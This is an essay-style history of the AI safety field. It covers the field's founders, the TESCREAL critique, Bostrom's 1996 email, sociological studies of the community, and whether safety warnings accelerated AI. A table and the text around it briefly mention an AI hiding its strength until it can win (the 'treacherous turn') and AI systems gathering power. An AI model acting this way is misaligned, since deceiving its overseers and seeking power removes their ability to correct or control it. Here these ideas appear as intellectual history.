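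In May Russell became chair of a committee to create the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined the association, says the aim was to give civil society a voice after governments' efforts to cooperate on AI had stalled. The association held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before an international summit on AI. According to SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, those present included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made current AI possible.

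The association recruits members rather than employees or students. It now has more than 2,000 members and affiliated organisations in industry, universities and government. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that its second conference, in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. That July the Future of Life Institute, which had brought the three communities together in Puerto Rico, published a record of a $1.95 million grant to the association in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026).

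## Disputes about how the field began

People in the AI safety field wrote much of its history. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline of early ideas, and Sandberg worked at FHI. Others dispute who deserves the credit, whether the field's transhumanist origins discredit it, and whether its warnings sped up the development of AI.

### Were there three founders?

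In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser argued that the field's early ideas developed over decades as they passed between people, rather than coming suddenly from "a Few Great Men". He told a commenter that he hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship". His argument is more believable because it makes his own institute look less original.

Many of the ideas do have older versions, several of them in fiction.

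| Idea | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines obey a kindly instruction and ruin people's lives | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, 1947 | Yudkowsky's essays on wishes and values, 2007 to 2009 |
| Machines design better machines | John von Neumann's lectures on automata, 1949; Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky's seed AI, 1999 |
| One power ends up ruling the world | Maxwell Cade's book *Other Worlds Than Ours*, 1966 | Bostrom's singleton |
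| An AI hides its strength until it can win | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Bostrom's "treacherous turn", 2014 |
| A machine learns ethics from examples of human behaviour | Good, 1982 | Russell's work on inferring preferences |

The later versions usually added an argument or a method. Ryan imagined one program that hid itself and gathered power, whereas Omohundro explained why programs with almost any goal would have reason to gather power. In a sentence or two, Good described a machine that learned ethics from examples. Ng and Russell later worked out which reward functions fit a given set of observations.

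Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993, so it does not show who contributed what after that. Burden and colleagues' account of the 2000s focuses on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but credits Omohundro with the "drives" that Bostrom later developed into instrumental convergence. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong's discussion of AI risk has changed, names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro as foundational theorists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) names only Bostrom and Yudkowsky. None of these lists includes Russell, whose safety programme came later.

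Omohundro has the best claim to join the list, because he published his paper on AI drives four years before Bostrom named instrumental convergence.

The other candidates contributed in different ways:

- **Hanson** was mainly a critic, but he also helped to start Yudkowsky's design work. In 1998 he invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky thought one of the other commentators underestimated how unlike humans an AI would be, and began the draft that grew into his first long paper on AI.
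- **Hibbard** published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. He expected designers to train a machine's values instead of programming them, which is closer to current practice than Yudkowsky's design was, but he did not build an institute or a following.
- **Goertzel** organised researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual task. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, writes that Bostrom's 2014 book "packaged up" arguments that Yudkowsky and others had made for years. This undersells Bostrom, who had published several of those arguments himself by 2003.
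- **Legg** suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, published a mathematical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition treats ability as separate from any particular goal, as the orthogonality thesis does.

Researchers in *machine ethics*, who study how to make machines behave morally, also started early. *Timeline of AI safety* traces the term to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop, and dates that field's first defining symposium to autumn 2005. Yet in January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on his own topic to cite. The two groups rarely read each other's work, because most machine ethicists were thinking about limited machines while Yudkowsky was thinking about superintelligence.

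Whether machine ethicists count as founders of AI safety depends on how the field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a broad definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and criticizes the tendency to define the field by future catastrophes. Machine ethicists count as founders under the broad definition, but mostly not under the narrower one.

People could easily come to worry about AI independently. The legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* discusses dangerous AI, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But Posner feared that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species", a rebellion story that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected. It is therefore reasonable to credit Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell with building lasting research programmes, but not with being the first to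 think of the dangers.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres care less about who had the ideas than about where those people got their values. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (working to bring about the singularity), cosmism (a hope that intelligence will spread through the universe), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). The argument that Gebru and Torres (2024) make in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, together with Torres's later explanation of it, runs roughly as follows:

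1. Profit alone does not explain why companies are trying to build AGI. The founders of the leading companies took that aim from the TESCREAL movements.
2. These movements share members, a history and the hope of a utopia populated by enhanced or digital beings.
3. That hope comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, promoted both eugenics and transhumanism.
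4. Racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. Their systems therefore harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.
5. Engineers can develop safety procedures for a defined task, but not for a machine that is meant to do everything.
6. Researchers should therefore build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

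Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone at these companies shares the ideology. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some of Torres's contacts at DeepMind are critical of it.

The fifth premise supports the conclusion independently of the history. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty in their joint paper, but they concluded that engineers must verify what a general AI is trying to do, whereas Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should not build one. The choice between these conclusions does not depend on the history involving Huxley.

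Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, also objects to how its members use the word "humanity". They count our descendants as part of it, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" occurring. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk supports this reading, since it refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. Someone who wants our own species to survive has good reason to reject that definition, but would still have strong reason to stop a machine from killing everyone.

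*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the argument to current policy. It links AI safety to eugenics and anti-Blackness, and criticizes AI companies for writing their own safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. The criticism of the companies is sound regardless of one's view of the history.

The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks the same visions in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, mainly because he thinks the science is bad. He argues that space settlement, mind uploading and endless growth face obstacles that their promoters ignore, and that dreams of escaping death distract wealthy technologists from present problems. This is a serious objection to the calculations in "Astronomical Waste", which assume that people could settle other stars. It weakens the case for AI safety much less, because a machine with the wrong goal could kill people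 without leaving Earth. Becker also doubts that machines will improve themselves to superintelligence, though this doubt is harder to maintain now that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Bostrom's 1996 email

Critics have cited one of Bostrom's old emails as evidence of racism in the movement. In 1996, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he told the Extropians' email list that he believed Black people were "more stupid" than white people, and he used a racial slur. He published the message himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archives for embarrassing material. The Daily Beast then reported it in *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*.

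In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom called the message disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He wrote that he did not support eugenics as commonly understood, but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening, including for some enhancements. He declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, since this was not his field. Many readers thought he should have rejected the idea outright. That August, Oxford's investigators told him they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

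The email is evidence about Bostrom as a student and about what people would post to that list, but not about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. It can still affect who joins the field. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls debating race and IQ "exceptionally emotionally tough".

Bostrom's published work offers Gebru and Torres better evidence. Critics have called his concern about "dysgenic pressures" eugenicist, as VICE noted in *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he considered whether humanity might become less intelligent if intellectually talented people had fewer children. This is an old eugenicist worry, and the paper is one of the field's founding texts. But he noted that IQ scores had been rising and thought genetic change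 would be too slow to matter, and nothing else in the paper depends on the concern.

### Does the origin matter?

The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, yet researchers of every political view use their methods. By the same reasoning, the orthogonality thesis should be judged by the argument for it, not by who first made it.

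This reply works better for factual claims than for values. No observation could show that a future of enhanced digital minds is better than one of ordinary human lives. If a small group chose that ideal for everyone, it is fair to ask who they were and whom they consulted.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, much as people share the concept of justice but disagree about what is just. Transhumanist hopes belong to one conception, and people who reject them can develop another. Russell's career shows that this is possible, since he came to the subject through research on rational agents. Torres is right that the Singularity Institute and FHI grew out of transhumanism, but the fear of machines dominating people did not. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces that fear to Wiener's 1960 essay, which appeared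 decades before the Extropians' list.

The acronym also groups together people who want opposite policies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if so, Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, which accelerationists want companies to build. Torres now partly agrees with Yudkowsky on current policy, objecting in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) to companies releasing extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent.

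### How sociologists have studied the community

Social scientists have asked how the AI safety community sustains its beliefs, a separate question from whether those beliefs are true. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography and highlights their findings about close networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone comes to think alike.

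Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was putting a lot of money into the field. His fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and they treated it as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideas behind it. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures that researchers make when the tobacco industry funds them.

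These findings explain how a mistaken belief could spread through the community, but they do not show whether one did. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study other groups in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms, so their work cannot show that AI safety is unusually insular. *Mind the Gap!*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, makes part of that comparison. It found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own fields, with few links between the two.

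### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Torres also told Hendrix that the people "screaming about AGI doom" are largely responsible for the race to build it. Altman tweeted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), and that he might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) recalls that Yudkowsky said he had cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, and suggests that Altman was trolling him. If so, the tweet alone is weak evidence.

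There is better evidence for Yudkowsky's part in getting DeepMind funded. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments and helped connect Thiel with the company. A LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012, Thiel had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and mainstream. This suggests that Yudkowsky's help was hard to replace in 2010 but much less so two years later. If DeepMind could have found other investors by then, his introduction may have brought the company forward by about two years.

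OpenAI's link to the warnings is less direct. According to Hagey, conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to OpenAI's founding. Goertzel writes that Bostrom's book briefly alarmed Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through their later lawsuit, fits the claim that fear of AI helped create another AI company.

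The counter-argument is that AI would have advanced anyway. Hassabis told Stanford GSB (2026) that the idea of working on AGI connects his work in chess, video games and neuroscience, a career that began long before he met Thiel. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Altman as saying of the singularity that he had "been waiting for this my whole life". Founders may remember their pasts in a flattering way, but the technical record also supports the argument. Burden and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then about every six months until 2015. Hinton's group in Toronto did not need Yudkowsky's warnings to make the breakthrough of 2012, and nor did the Google researchers who in 2017 invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

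However, someone had to decide to build very large language models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that a university could have afforded to train the first GPT model, but OpenAI did it in 2018. According to the review of *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and DeepMind fell behind after underestimating the benefits of scale around 2019. Without OpenAI, these models might have arrived later. If OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, this is the best evidence that the warnings hastened AI.

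Private records from the time could be a better test of that condition than tweets or interviews. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman has already shown how revealing such records can be. In a 2022 email that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small open model "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Similar records from 2010 and 2015 could show who else was willing to fund DeepMind, and whether OpenAI's founders would have gone ahead without Bostrom's book.

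Researchers could also compare laboratories that the warnings influenced with laboratories that they didn't. Andrew Ng, Russell's co-author on inverse reinforcement learning, co-founded the Google Brain team in 2011 and later dismissed fears of superintelligence. If teams like his were moving towards large general models as fast as the influenced laboratories were, the warnings probably made little difference to when such models appeared.

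Proof that the warnings sped up AI development would not show that they did more harm than good, because they also led people to work on safety. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose each lost year of preparation raised the risk of disaster by two percentage points and the safety work lowered it by ten. The warnings would then have reduced the risk by four points overall if they brought dangerous AI forward by three years, but raised it by two points if they brought it forward by six.
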